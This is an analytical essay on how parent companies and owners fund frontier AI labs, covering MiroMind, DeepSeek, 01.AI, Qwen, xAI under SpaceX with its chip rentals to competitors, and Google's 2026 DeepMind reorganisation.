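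Shanda also changed its description of Dai's job, from co-founder in 2025 to someone who had been an adviser "since its early stages" in the January statement. A co-founder would usually expect to own part of the company, which an adviser may not. If MiroMind's account of the offer is right, Dai accepted that he needed its permission to continue his own line of work. He probably could not buy the rights with cash, so he offered shares, as Aghion and Tirole predicted researchers without much money would.

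### The wall between China and the rest

MiroMind quickly replaced Dai, naming Simon Shaolei Du, Bo An and Kaiyu Yang as lead scientists on 12 March. They were in charge of training reasoning models, of the software that runs AI agents, and of a laboratory for verifiable AI. Du came from the University of Washington and had worked at xAI, and An was a professor in Singapore. According to MiroMind (2026), their joint project was a system for hard problems whose answers a computer could formally verify, as it can check each step of a mathematical proof. This was a change from the work on open search tools that Dai had led, but it still served Chen's aim of machines that make discoveries.

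In April Chen told Bloomberg that MiroMind had banned its Chinese and overseas operations from sharing information or code, and was minimising the movement of staff, data and assets between them. He had previously hoped to bring Chinese and other researchers together, and he compared the policy to "cutting off our own limbs" but called it a necessary compromise. On 27 April Beijing ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal. On 12 May MiroMind stopped offering MiroThinker in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, citing "business adjustments" (OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao’s MiroMind halts China services*).

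Separate subsidiaries made this division easier. Shanda could assign research to one company and products to another without breaking up a single employer, and could in principle sell either. But the legal structure gave it little protection. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer who advises on Chinese law, said of the Manus case that regulators "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure" to where the technology came from (Fortune (2026)). Chen says he satisfied officials by restricting which people and code could cross the border, which seems to have mattered more than where he had registered the companies.

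MiroMind did not remain purely a research company for long. By April it was close to earning meaningful revenue from asset managers and energy infrastructure companies, and it planned to raise money from outside investors in the second half of 2026. Those customers suit a forecasting model, but they will want forecasts about their own businesses, and the investors will have views on how much time the scientists should spend on anything else.

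### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023. News reports disagree about who funded it. Fortune (2026) describes the hedge fund High-Flyer as DeepSeek's owner, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* reports that the fund provided all of the lab's money. The Information instead reports that the money came from Liang's personal wealth, and Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* puts his holding in DeepSeek at nearly 90% before June 2026. These reports are easier to reconcile if Liang held much of his stake through companies connected with the fund. In any case, Liang had founded both businesses, and there was no separate parent whose executives might have disagreed with him.

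A hedge fund is a good parent for a lab in some ways. High-Flyer uses mathematical models to trade, so it already employed people who could write fast software and had built clusters of Nvidia chips for its own work. It could let DeepSeek give its models away because its income did not depend on selling AI and, unlike Google, it had no search business that a new model might damage.

The disadvantage is that a fund's income is uneven and, by AI standards, small. High-Flyer returned 56.6% in 2025 and manages about $10 billion, according to Catenaa, a small news site whose figures are unconfirmed. If all the growth came from trading, the fund began the year with about $6.4 billion and made $3.6 billion. Hedge fund managers often keep about a fifth of the profits, which here would be roughly $720 million before they paid their staff, though High-Flyer's real fees may be quite different. Even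 this exceptional year would probably have covered only a few days of the $72 billion that Meta put into AI in 2025.

DeepSeek concentrated on making models cheaper to train and run. One of its designs, multi-head latent attention, compresses what a model has to keep in memory about the text it has already read. Another divides the model into many small parts and uses only a few of them for each word. The savings let DeepSeek cut its prices enough to start a price war among Chinese developers in 2024. Its V3 and R1 models drew worldwide attention in early 2025 because they performed close to the best American models at a much lower reported cost. Liang got these results without a large sales force or a popular product to support. A lab with limited compute also has more reason to work on efficiency than one whose parent keeps buying chips, so DeepSeek's small budget may have contributed to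 its focus on efficiency.

### DeepSeek takes outside money

In April 2026 DeepSeek was reportedly seeking at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion or more. The money would not have bought many chips, and *Chinese AI star DeepSeek eyes $10 billion valuation* (Zhang, 2026) linked the plan to staff pay. DeepSeek's employees could receive share options, but nobody knew what the shares were worth until an outsider bought some, while rivals could offer shares with a known price. Having a single patient owner helped the research budget but made it harder to keep the researchers.

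DeepSeek's fundraising plan grew about 25-fold within two months. The company closed a round of 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June, and a July filing implied that it was worth 351 billion yuan, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. The Information's explanation was that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed DeepSeek. People familiar with the deal told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that the money was for research and computing infrastructure. Both explanations are consistent with DeepSeek having good methods but an owner that could no longer pay for enough chips.

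Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself. Most other investors had to invest through a partnership that he manages instead of buying shares in DeepSeek. They received no votes and agreed not to sell for five years, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which cites a Reuters report whose claims Reuters could not independently verify. The table combines the reported amounts with the valuation in the filing.

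| Investor | Amount (billion yuan) | Share of the round | Share of DeepSeek | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | 40% | 5.7% | Controls the company |
| Tencent | 10 | 20% | 2.8% | None |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 | 10% | 1.4% | None |
| China's national AI fund | about 1 | 2% | 0.3% | Its own |
| Others, including NetEase and JD.com | about 14 | 28% | 4.0% | None |

If Liang owned 90% before the round and all the money bought new shares, he owned about 83% afterwards. His own 20 billion yuan offset more than a third of the dilution he would otherwise have faced. The government's fund, which at one stage had planned to lead the round, is the only outside investor with votes. It can sell when it likes, but its 0.3% of the votes is too small to decide anything. Any influence it has must come from being part of a state that also regulates DeepSeek, much as officials influenced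 MiroMind without owning a share in it.

Liang promised investors that DeepSeek would continue to pursue AGI and to publish its models openly. Jiang and Chen reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that he repeated the AGI aim many times. Managers also told potential investors that research would come before short-term commercial plans. Some investors have still pressed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users, and it has expanded the teams that build agents, which could bring in revenue. Investors without votes cannot force such changes, but they can decline to invest again, and DeepSeek sought more money within weeks.

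Sacra, citing Crunchbase, reports that DeepSeek raised a further $15.9 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $90 billion. If that valuation includes the new money and Liang bought none of the new shares, his stake would have fallen to about 68%, still easily enough to control DeepSeek. Liang had run DeepSeek for about three years before he needed outside money, and the October round came about four months after the first and was twice as large.

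### Sinovation and 01.AI

Lee's position at 01.AI looks similar to Liang's at DeepSeek. He was both 01.AI's chief executive and Sinovation's chairman in February 2026, when the Global AI Innovation Governance Center's *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* introduced him by both titles. He could therefore request money as head of the lab and consider the request as head of the group.

But Sinovation is a venture capital firm, which mostly invests other people's money. Such firms usually raise funds that last about ten years, and they must sell their investments and return the proceeds by the end. They also spread each fund across many companies because most start-ups fail. Both practices suit the investors but make it hard to pay for ever larger models at one company. Chen and Liang, by contrast, could put as much of their own fortunes into one lab as they wanted.

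01.AI launched in 2023 and trained the Yi series of open models. By early 2025 Lee had decided to stop training the largest models and focus on smaller ones and business applications. His conversation in February 2026 was about putting groups of AI agents to work, a subject more relevant to a company that uses models than to one competing to build the biggest.

01.AI's retreat is hard to call a case of a parent cutting its lab, because Lee ran both. An independent start-up with the same bank balance would probably have made the same choice, especially once DeepSeek was giving away stronger models than the start-up could afford to train. The retreat is therefore better evidence about the cost of compute than about incubation.

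### Alibaba and Qwen

Alibaba came closest to testing the holding-company structure. In March 2023 it announced that it would become a holding company over six business groups, each with its own chief executive and board, and that most of them could raise outside money or list their shares. Its AI models belonged to the cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies. In May Alibaba decided to spin off the cloud business completely. In November it cancelled the spin-off, saying that American restrictions on exports of advanced chips might hurt the cloud company's prospects.

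If Alibaba had gone ahead with the separation, Qwen's researchers would have worked for a smaller listed company whose shareholders cared mainly about cloud computing. They would also have had less access to the group's money, because Alibaba planned to become a looser holding company. Because Alibaba dropped the plan, profits from online shopping remained available to pay for chips. The shortage of chips drove the decision, and the future of the researchers was at most a small part of it.

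Alibaba also had a clear commercial use for the models. It let anyone download many of the Qwen models, and businesses that build on them are likely customers for its cloud service. This gives the group a reason to keep funding the research, but researchers and cloud customers need the same chips. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, told the January conference in Beijing that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. Alibaba gives up more revenue by using chips for experiments when they are scarcer.

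Lin left within the next four months. In May Yicai Global (2026) called him Qwen's former technical lead and cited a report by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that he had started a company to work on subjects including world models and embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots or other machines). According to 36Kr, Lin had recruited people from ByteDance and Tencent and was seeking funding at a valuation of about $2 billion.

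Lin and LeCun both left a large company and chose world models, but their reasons may have differed. LeCun had publicly attacked Meta's strategy, while a $2 billion valuation may be enough to explain why Lin left, whatever he thought of Alibaba's strategy. Alibaba kept the Qwen models, the computers and most of the team, so losing Lin probably disrupted it less than losing Liang would disrupt DeepSeek.

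### Patience and dependence on one person

*Founder of Tianqiao & Chrissy Chen Institute Urges Patience in Brain-Tech Investing* (Zhang, 2025) reports a speech in which Chen argued for "patient capital", his name for the money and advice he offers researchers through the long stretch from basic research to a product people buy. An owner without outside shareholders can offer this because no one can demand a dividend, sell shares in protest or vote in a new board.

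Scharfstein and Stein's model suggests a further advantage. A chief executive who owned 90% of the company would stop subsidising a weak division by the time the last pound in the strong one produced about 1.02 times as much (1 + 0.02/0.9). For one who enjoyed only 2% of output, the limit was 2 times. Liang would be taking nearly all of any subsidy from his own money. The argument assumes that the owner wants profit, but Chen wants AI that is alive in some sense, and he can't learn from a market price whether this is a mistake.

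The lab also depends on the owner's health, fortune, judgement and legal position. As a rough illustration, suppose that each backer has a 10% chance each year of stopping for good. A lab with one backer then has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of still being funded after ten years. With three backers, any one of whom could fund the lab alone, the chance is 72%. The real advantage is smaller because investors tend to lose interest at the same time, and few could fund a frontier lab alone.

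Neither Chen nor Liang has lost interest so far. Despite their money, Chen could not remove the border between his researchers and Liang could not buy enough computing power. Elon Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, has far more money than either. Liang has at least kept his investors from hurrying him. Most of those who joined in June 2026 cannot vote against him, and they cannot sell until 2031.

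## xAI under SpaceX, 2025–2026

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, and its researchers built the Grok models. By 2026 SpaceX owned the lab and earned more from AI than from rockets or satellites, mostly by renting chips to Grok's competitors. The sale changed where xAI's money came from and which other businesses had a claim on it, but Musk still controlled the lab and made the final decisions.

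### How SpaceX came to own the lab

xAI bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025. X gave Grok a large audience and a constant supply of new posts to draw on. SpaceX bought the combined group on 2 February 2026 and paid in its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to *SpaceX уволила 60 разработчиков Grok Imagine, оставив ИИ-генератор почти без команды* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

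Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal, so no unrelated buyer agreed to pay the $250 billion price. Because of this common control, SpaceX recast its earlier results in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to include X and xAI, even for years when it owned neither.

SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares to the public in June 2026 at $135 each, for about $75 billion. Musk holds a majority of the votes, so the new shareholders cannot overrule him, but he still has reasons to care about the share price. SpaceX had paid for xAI in shares and planned to buy the coding company Cursor, its next large AI purchase, the same way.

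On 6 May 2026 Musk announced that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company and sell its products as SpaceXAI, according to Fifthrow's business blog post *From xAI to SpaceXAI*. The change would make the lab more like a division of SpaceX. The newsletter The Signal still described SpaceXAI as a subsidiary in August, so the legal change may have taken longer than the announcement implied. By the autumn SpaceX was calling the business Super Intelligence.

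### The founders leave

Eleven people founded xAI with Musk, and Fifthrow reports that all of them had left by late March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), half of the founding team had left by 11 February, nine days after SpaceX's purchase took effect. Two had left that week. Musk then told staff that he was organising xAI into four areas. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists these as Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a software company that AI agents would run.

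The purchase may have hastened the later departures, but it cannot have caused the first ones, which began in early 2025. The founders' xAI shares became shares in a company that was about to go public, which probably made it easier for them to leave. Fortune also described tension inside xAI over the pace of product development and the technical demands on staff. Musk was frustrated with the company's AI companions, chatbots with their own personalities, because people used them less than he had expected.

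A former employee quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* complained that xAI had let its safety team go and had little review of its models left, and partly blamed this for Grok's turn toward sexual content. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but if it is right, Musk cut a research function at xAI without any pressure from a parent company's other businesses.

In Seru's study, most inventors stayed after a merger and produced less novel work. At xAI, the people who had set the research agenda left before SpaceX signed its first contract to rent out chips, so the rentals cannot have driven them away.

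### Who paid for the research

SpaceX's AI segment includes X and its advertising as well as Grok and the data centres. In 2025 it had revenue of about $3.2 billion and lost $6.4 billion, so it spent roughly three dollars for every dollar it took in, not counting capital spending.

| $ billion | 2025 | January–March 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity (mostly Starlink) operating profit | 4.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
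| AI operating profit or loss | −6.4 | −2.5 | 0.4 |
| AI capital spending | 12.7 | 7.7 | 16.4 |
| Total capital spending | 20.7 | 10.1 | 19.6 |
| AI share of capital spending | 61% | 76% | 84% |

The first two columns come from the prospectus SpaceX filed in May 2026. The third combines figures from The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*, CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* and Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*.

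SpaceX did not own xAI in 2025, and xAI raised money from its own investors and lenders. The recast accounts report the two businesses together for that year, so they do not show that Starlink paid for Grok, although Starlink's profit would have covered about 70% of the AI loss. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, which would be less than a sixth of the AI segment's capital spending that year.

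After SpaceX bought the lab, Starlink still could not pay for much of the lab's spending. In the first quarter of 2026, the Connectivity segment earned $2.1 billion before depreciation, share-based pay and some other items, and spent $1.3 billion on its own equipment and satellites, leaving about $0.75 billion. On the same rough measure, the AI segment needed $8.3 billion, with $0.6 billion to cover its losses and $7.7 billion for capital spending. Starlink's surplus would have covered about 9% of this. SpaceX's total liabilities rose by $9.8 billion over the quarter, which suggests that lenders and suppliers covered much of the rest.

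The June share sale therefore mattered much more to the AI business than Starlink's cash. The $75 billion it raised would pay for about nine quarters of AI spending at the first quarter's rate. Starlink helped indirectly, because investors were also buying a profitable satellite business. An independent xAI would probably have found it harder to raise as much, given its losses.

None of these figures is a research budget. The AI segment's capital spending pays for data centres that serve Grok's users and X. Since May 2026 it has also paid for chips that other companies rent. An outsider can see that the parent is spending far more on AI, but not whether its researchers are getting more money.

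### Renting chips to competitors

In May 2026, SpaceX signed its first large rental contract, agreeing to supply Anthropic with about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI models) from Colossus and Colossus II, the data centres xAI had built in Memphis. Google signed a contract on 5 June, the main terms of which are reported by Virginia Business. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) quotes the monthly fee from SpaceX's filing.

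| Customer | Monthly fee | Chips | Planned end | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May terms | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 | May 2029 | Either party, on 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| Google | $920 million from October 2026 | About 110,000 | June 2029 | Either party, on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 |

Anthropic soon committed to much more. Its payments to SpaceX could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 and $120.5 billion in total by 2029, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026), which cites the disclosures for Anthropic's stock-market listing. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $37 billion a year, about twice SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

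A third customer, Reflection AI, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July to rent chips. Its co-founder Ioannis Antonoglou had left DeepMind, where he had access to its parent company's chips. Nvidia had invested $800 million in Reflection, which then rented Nvidia chips that SpaceX had bought, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

The contract totals are much larger than the sums the customers have to pay. Google's 33 monthly payments add up to $30.4 billion. But if Google gave notice as soon as it could, at the start of 2027, it would leave around the end of March after paying about $5.5 billion for six months. Anthropic can also leave its larger agreements on 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027.

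SpaceX can also end the Anthropic contract, which matters more to SpaceX's researchers than Anthropic's right to leave. SpaceX told investors that the contract allowed it to take capacity back for its own projects if needed, and Musk wrote on X in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. The 90-day notice still makes these chips harder to recover than chips used by another internal team, which Musk could reassign the same day.

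The rental business grew quickly. The AI segment's revenue was $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. In the third quarter it was $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier, and made up 52% of SpaceX's $14.58 billion in revenue. The purchase of Cursor and higher Grok sales account for some of the growth, but CNA reported that most of the segment's revenue came from renting out computing capacity.

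One customer, listed in the filing as Customer B, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified it as Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok. The customer's share would be about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the revenue of the AI segment, which develops Grok.

### Were the chips idle?

Renting out chips takes computing power from researchers only if they would otherwise have used it, and there is good evidence that xAI had more than it could use. Internal documents indicated that the company used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can't compete*, which summarises a New York Times report of 23 November 2026. SpaceX did not yet own xAI that year, so it cannot have left the chips unused to make room for tenants.

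SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and Ludlow (2026) gave a technical reason in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*. Musk's company had planned to train its most advanced models across three data-centre campuses, but it ran into latency, or delays in sending data, when it connected Colossus 1 to the other two. The chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, so a slow connection between sites can hold up all of them.

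Grok also had too few paying users to keep the chips busy. The analyst Chkaiban told *Fortune* in May 2026 that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. Anthropic had more users than its computers could serve. By renting directly to Anthropic, SpaceX could also earn the profit margin a cloud company would otherwise take. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* described the contract as a way to make money from dormant capacity.

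Researchers at xAI may have needed all of its chips for part of the year even though average use was low. A lab that used all of its chips for five months and a tenth of them for the other seven would average 47.5% use, but renting out half of the chips for the whole year would halve the size of its largest training run. The reports do not give xAI's use by month, so they don't show whether this happened.

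SpaceX also rented out GPUs beyond its oldest site, Colossus 1. Saleem (2026) put that site at a little over 220,000 GPUs in May, so at least 100,000 of Anthropic's 325,000 probably came from Colossus II, nearly a fifth of the 550,000 chips Saleem reported there. Reflection's chips were also in Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5, its next large model.

SpaceX maintained that it had enough capacity for its own models. In May it wrote that the Anthropic contract let it earn money from "unused" capacity, but the June version dropped that word and referred to a portion of its capacity. The lawyers may only have wanted a safer phrase, since "unused" would be harder to defend as the rentals grew.

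Idle chips are a good explanation for the rental of Colossus 1 but a weaker one for the rentals that followed. xAI had overbuilt, and its engineers struggled to use Colossus 1, so renting it out probably did little harm to the research. By the summer, SpaceX was renting out chips at the site where it trained Grok. Its computing capacity also grew from about 1 gigawatt in the spring to 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September, and some of the new capacity could have gone to the lab.

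### What an experiment costs when the chips have a buyer

Under its contract, Google rents about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or roughly $8,400 per GPU, including the processors, memory and other equipment that come with it. At that rate, an experiment that occupies 10,000 of these GPUs for a month costs SpaceX about $84 million in lost rent. This opportunity cost does not appear in the accounts as a research expense.

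An average price per chip can mislead if the last few thousand chips are worth less than the first. Google's contract partly removes this problem. If SpaceX delivers fewer chips than it promised, Google can accept the smaller number and pay proportionately less, so SpaceX loses the average price for each missing chip. The New York Times put Google's payment at about $800 million a month instead of $920 million, possibly because SpaceX delivered only about 96,000 chips. That would leave the price per chip unchanged, but nobody has confirmed the shortfall.

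Anthropic's original contract works out to a much lower price, about $3,800 a month per chip ($1.25 billion a month for 325,000 chips). At that rate, a 10,000-chip experiment would cost $38 million a month. Anthropic rented more chips, and many of those in Colossus 1 were older models, which could explain much of the difference.

Even the lower figure is large compared with Grok's sales. Chkaiban estimated these at less than $1 billion a year, or no more than $83 million a month, about what Google would pay for 10,000 chips. If the estimate was roughly right, a month-long experiment on 10,000 of the better chips could cost as much as Grok earned from all its customers that month.

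At the price Google pays, an experiment that uses 10,000 chips for three months costs SpaceX about $250 million in lost rent. If the experiment has a one-in-ten chance of success, a success has to be worth at least $2.5 billion for SpaceX to break even, before counting researchers' pay. Some results would be worth that much to a company willing to spend $60 billion on Cursor. But an executive has to believe the estimate before the work starts, while Google's rent is already under contract.

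Small experiments are much cheaper. Using 100 chips for a month gives up about $840,000 in rent. The pressure is greatest on ideas that a lab can test only at large scale, and on the later stages of projects that did well in small trials. A parent could therefore keep paying for many small projects while dropping most of those that need a large cluster.

These costs depend on a customer wanting the chips. When half of Colossus was idle, an extra experiment there cost little more than electricity and staff time. By November 2026 there was plenty of demand. Musk said at a conference that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts of computing power, nearly six times SpaceX's total capacity at the end of September, although Anthropic had not signed a contract for it. With that much demand, SpaceX gives up potential revenue on almost every chip it keeps for research.

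SpaceX's researchers already know of a better use for their resources, renting out computing power, and roughly how much it pays, whereas the managers in Brusco and Panunzi's model only had to worry that a better use might appear. Any company with a large cluster could face the same choice between research and rental income, whether or not it is a holding company. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) described reports that Meta was also in talks to rent computing power to Anthropic, in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years.

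### Revenue per GPU

In August, Musk temporarily renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them* (2026), another summary of the New York Times report. He told engineers that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores. He also threatened to fire anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was failing to compete, and began asking selected engineers to explain each week how they were using the chips.

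After a year in which xAI used less than half of Colossus, it was reasonable to ask engineers what they needed. Ranking GPU uses by current revenue is harder to defend, because it would put nearly all long-term research last. A GPU rented at Google's price brings in about $8,400 a month, and one running Grok for paying customers brings in whatever they pay. A GPU testing a new training method brings in nothing until the method reaches a product, which may take a year or never happen.

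There is no evidence that Musk applied the measure this strictly. SpaceX was still training Grok, even though training also earns nothing until the model is ready. But even without seeing a project cancelled, researchers who have to justify a cluster every week are more likely to propose work with quick, measurable results.

SpaceX ended its AI companions project in September. It also moved Tesla engineers from a project called Digital Optimus to work on Grok's core abilities. In November Michael Nicolls, president of the AI division, announced that he was disbanding the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, which generates images and video. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) reported that some of the team lost their jobs. The Information reported that SpaceX had dismissed 60 people and kept a small group to support the product, which remained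 available.

Imagine was one of the four areas around which Musk organised the lab in February. Nine months later it had lost nearly all its staff, so researchers could not rely even on a place in the official plan. Because SpaceX's spending on AI kept rising over the same period, this is a clear case of deprioritisation by the definition used for Google and Meta.

The cuts do not closely resemble what happened to FAIR, though. The companions were a consumer product that had disappointed Musk before SpaceX owned the lab, and Imagine was a product as well as a research programme. OpenAI, which has no parent company like SpaceX, stopped work on its own video generator, Sora, in March 2026. Video generation uses a lot of computing power, and customers can more easily measure the value of a tool that writes code. Both companies probably concluded that they would earn more by using their chips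 for coding tools.

SpaceX put much of its AI effort into coding. In April it had agreed to supply Cursor with computing power in return for an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX would have owed $10 billion in fees if it had declined to buy, and it completed the purchase in August. It expected data on how programmers use Cursor, including their prompts and corrections, to improve Grok. The purchase redirected the lab towards a commercial problem, but it gave the remaining researchers data that xAI had lacked.

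Grok does not seem to have suffered in the short run. The Signal judged that a model released in August, five months after the last founder left, had caught up with OpenAI's and cost much less to use. The newsletter doubted that the model alone could explain such a fast recovery. Musk seemed less impressed, judging by the name he gave the group chat that month, and Nicolls told staff in November that they were falling behind Anthropic.

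SpaceX can spend Anthropic's rent on more chips to rent out, instead of using it to help Grok catch up. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, told the New York Times that renting brought in substantially more than Grok did. If Anthropic left in 2027, SpaceX's own lab could have hundreds of thousands of chips available after 90 days' notice. But SpaceX would also lose about a third of its revenue, and might look for another tenant before offering the chips to its researchers. It was already in talks with the Pentagon in July.

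## Google takes closer control of DeepMind and invests in a team that left, 2026

Google was short of chips in 2026 even though it designs its own, and its AI lab and its cloud customers both wanted more. On 5 August Pichai changed who ran Google DeepMind. The same day, four of Google's best-known engineers left to start a company called Discovery Loop, and Alphabet invested in it. Google took closer control of DeepMind but did not control Discovery Loop, so the episode is a good test of how much less power an investor has than an owner.

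### How Gemini fell behind

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the lab in August, had been gaining power for more than a year. He joined DeepMind in 2012 and became its chief technology officer, serving as Hassabis's deputy. In June 2025 he also became Google's chief AI architect, a new post reporting directly to Hassabis's boss, Pichai, according to Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. The new job was to build Gemini into Google's products, and Kavukcuoglu moved from London to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

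Gemini 3 led its rivals only briefly after its release in November 2025. In April 2026, as Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster. *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, bases this account on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Brin has no executive title, but he and his co-founder hold most of Alphabet's votes. One of the seven said Brin had used his influence to direct resources towards subjects such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help.

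The most worrying gap was in coding. DeepMind set up a special team in April to improve its models on long programming tasks, according to JawaPos' *Sergey Brin Akui Google Kalah Cepat dari Anthropic di AI Coding Agents* (2026), an Indonesian summary of a report in The Information. Brin and Kavukcuoglu supervised the team directly. It trained a model on Google's private code. Google could not release that model but could use what it learned from it to build its public models. Google's finance chief had said in February that AI agents wrote about half of the company's code, while the head of Anthropic's coding product put his company's figure at almost 100%. Both figures are self-reported, and the companies may have counted differently.

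In May Google promised to release its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. By early August it had missed three release dates, according to Nolan (2026) in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*. Three DeepMind engineers told her that the company had not given coding enough priority. Two of Reuters's sources said that Google had too little computing capacity and that disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding with fewer resources.

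If the engineers who complained about coding are right, Google's problem was closer to the even allocations that finance chiefs described to Hoang and colleagues than to ruthlessly picking winners. Gemini had to serve Search, the app, Cloud and several kinds of media, and each use had an advocate. A single executive who could move chips to coding might have fixed this sooner. The engineers' complaint therefore partly supports the tighter control that many of their colleagues disliked.

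Other explanations are also plausible. Company sources partly blamed low morale for the delay, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google had agreed in April to let the American military use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

### The June departures

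Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, announced in June that he was leaving for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, announced days later that he was joining Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% on the next trading day. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper.

Shazeer had left Google once before, frustrated that it was slow to release a chatbot he had helped build. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal to license the technology of his start-up, Character.AI, for a reported $2.7 billion. He stayed for about two years. By comparison, Google bought DeepMind for a few hundred million dollars and kept Hassabis for more than a decade.

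Neither Shazeer nor Jumper publicly explained why he left. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, doubted that money was the main reason, because both men were already rich and Google had been giving some DeepMind researchers stock awards that they could cash in sooner than usual. Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, thought Jumper would have left only for a better scientific opportunity, which would be worse news for Google than a departure over money.

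Money probably mattered more for less famous staff. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic held shares in companies that planned to list on the stock market, and those shares could multiply in value. DeepMind's researchers held Alphabet shares, which even a brilliant model would raise only modestly. Current and former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, about the appeal of rivals' shares, along with poor morale and cash offers from Meta and Microsoft. DeepMind was still growing, though, and was hiring about two researchers and engineers for each one who left, according to figures Nolan obtained from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information.

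### The August reorganisation

On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, and nobody received the title of chief executive. According to Pichai and Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on major decisions.

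A chair usually leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but Hassabis has no such board as chair of Google DeepMind, which is an organisation within Google. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would advise the lab's leaders "across models and research" while concentrating on the future of AGI. Hassabis therefore has a higher title in the holding company but much less formal power over the lab he founded.

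At a meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that their daily work would not change. They also said that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, according to two of Reuters' sources. Reuters did not name the teams. The move may not affect research directly, but it leaves the head of the lab with fewer staff of his own and makes a later separation harder.

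Google Cloud's leaders welcomed the change. One of Reuters' sources said they expected it to ease their arguments with DeepMind over the supply of Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs. Kavukcuoglu had been their main contact at the lab before his promotion. They may have expected more chips for their customers, or only quicker decisions from someone they knew. Either way, their approval is not reassuring for researchers whose work has no product.

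Alphabet's spending on data centres and equipment had also just pushed its cash flow below zero for the first time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). This gave Pichai more reason to ask what each research project would earn. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on the day of the reorganisation.

### What the staff said and what Google denied

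Many employees in London learned of the reorganisation when it became public. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving to Mountain View and that the lab was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to California. The company said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy" under Kavukcuoglu.

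Both sides may be right about location. Many leaders stayed in London, but the person who makes the decisions works in Mountain View. Sebastian Borgeaud, who runs the special coding team, had also moved there from Britain, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. The article cites a Bloomberg report that the reorganisation concentrated Google's AI leadership in California.

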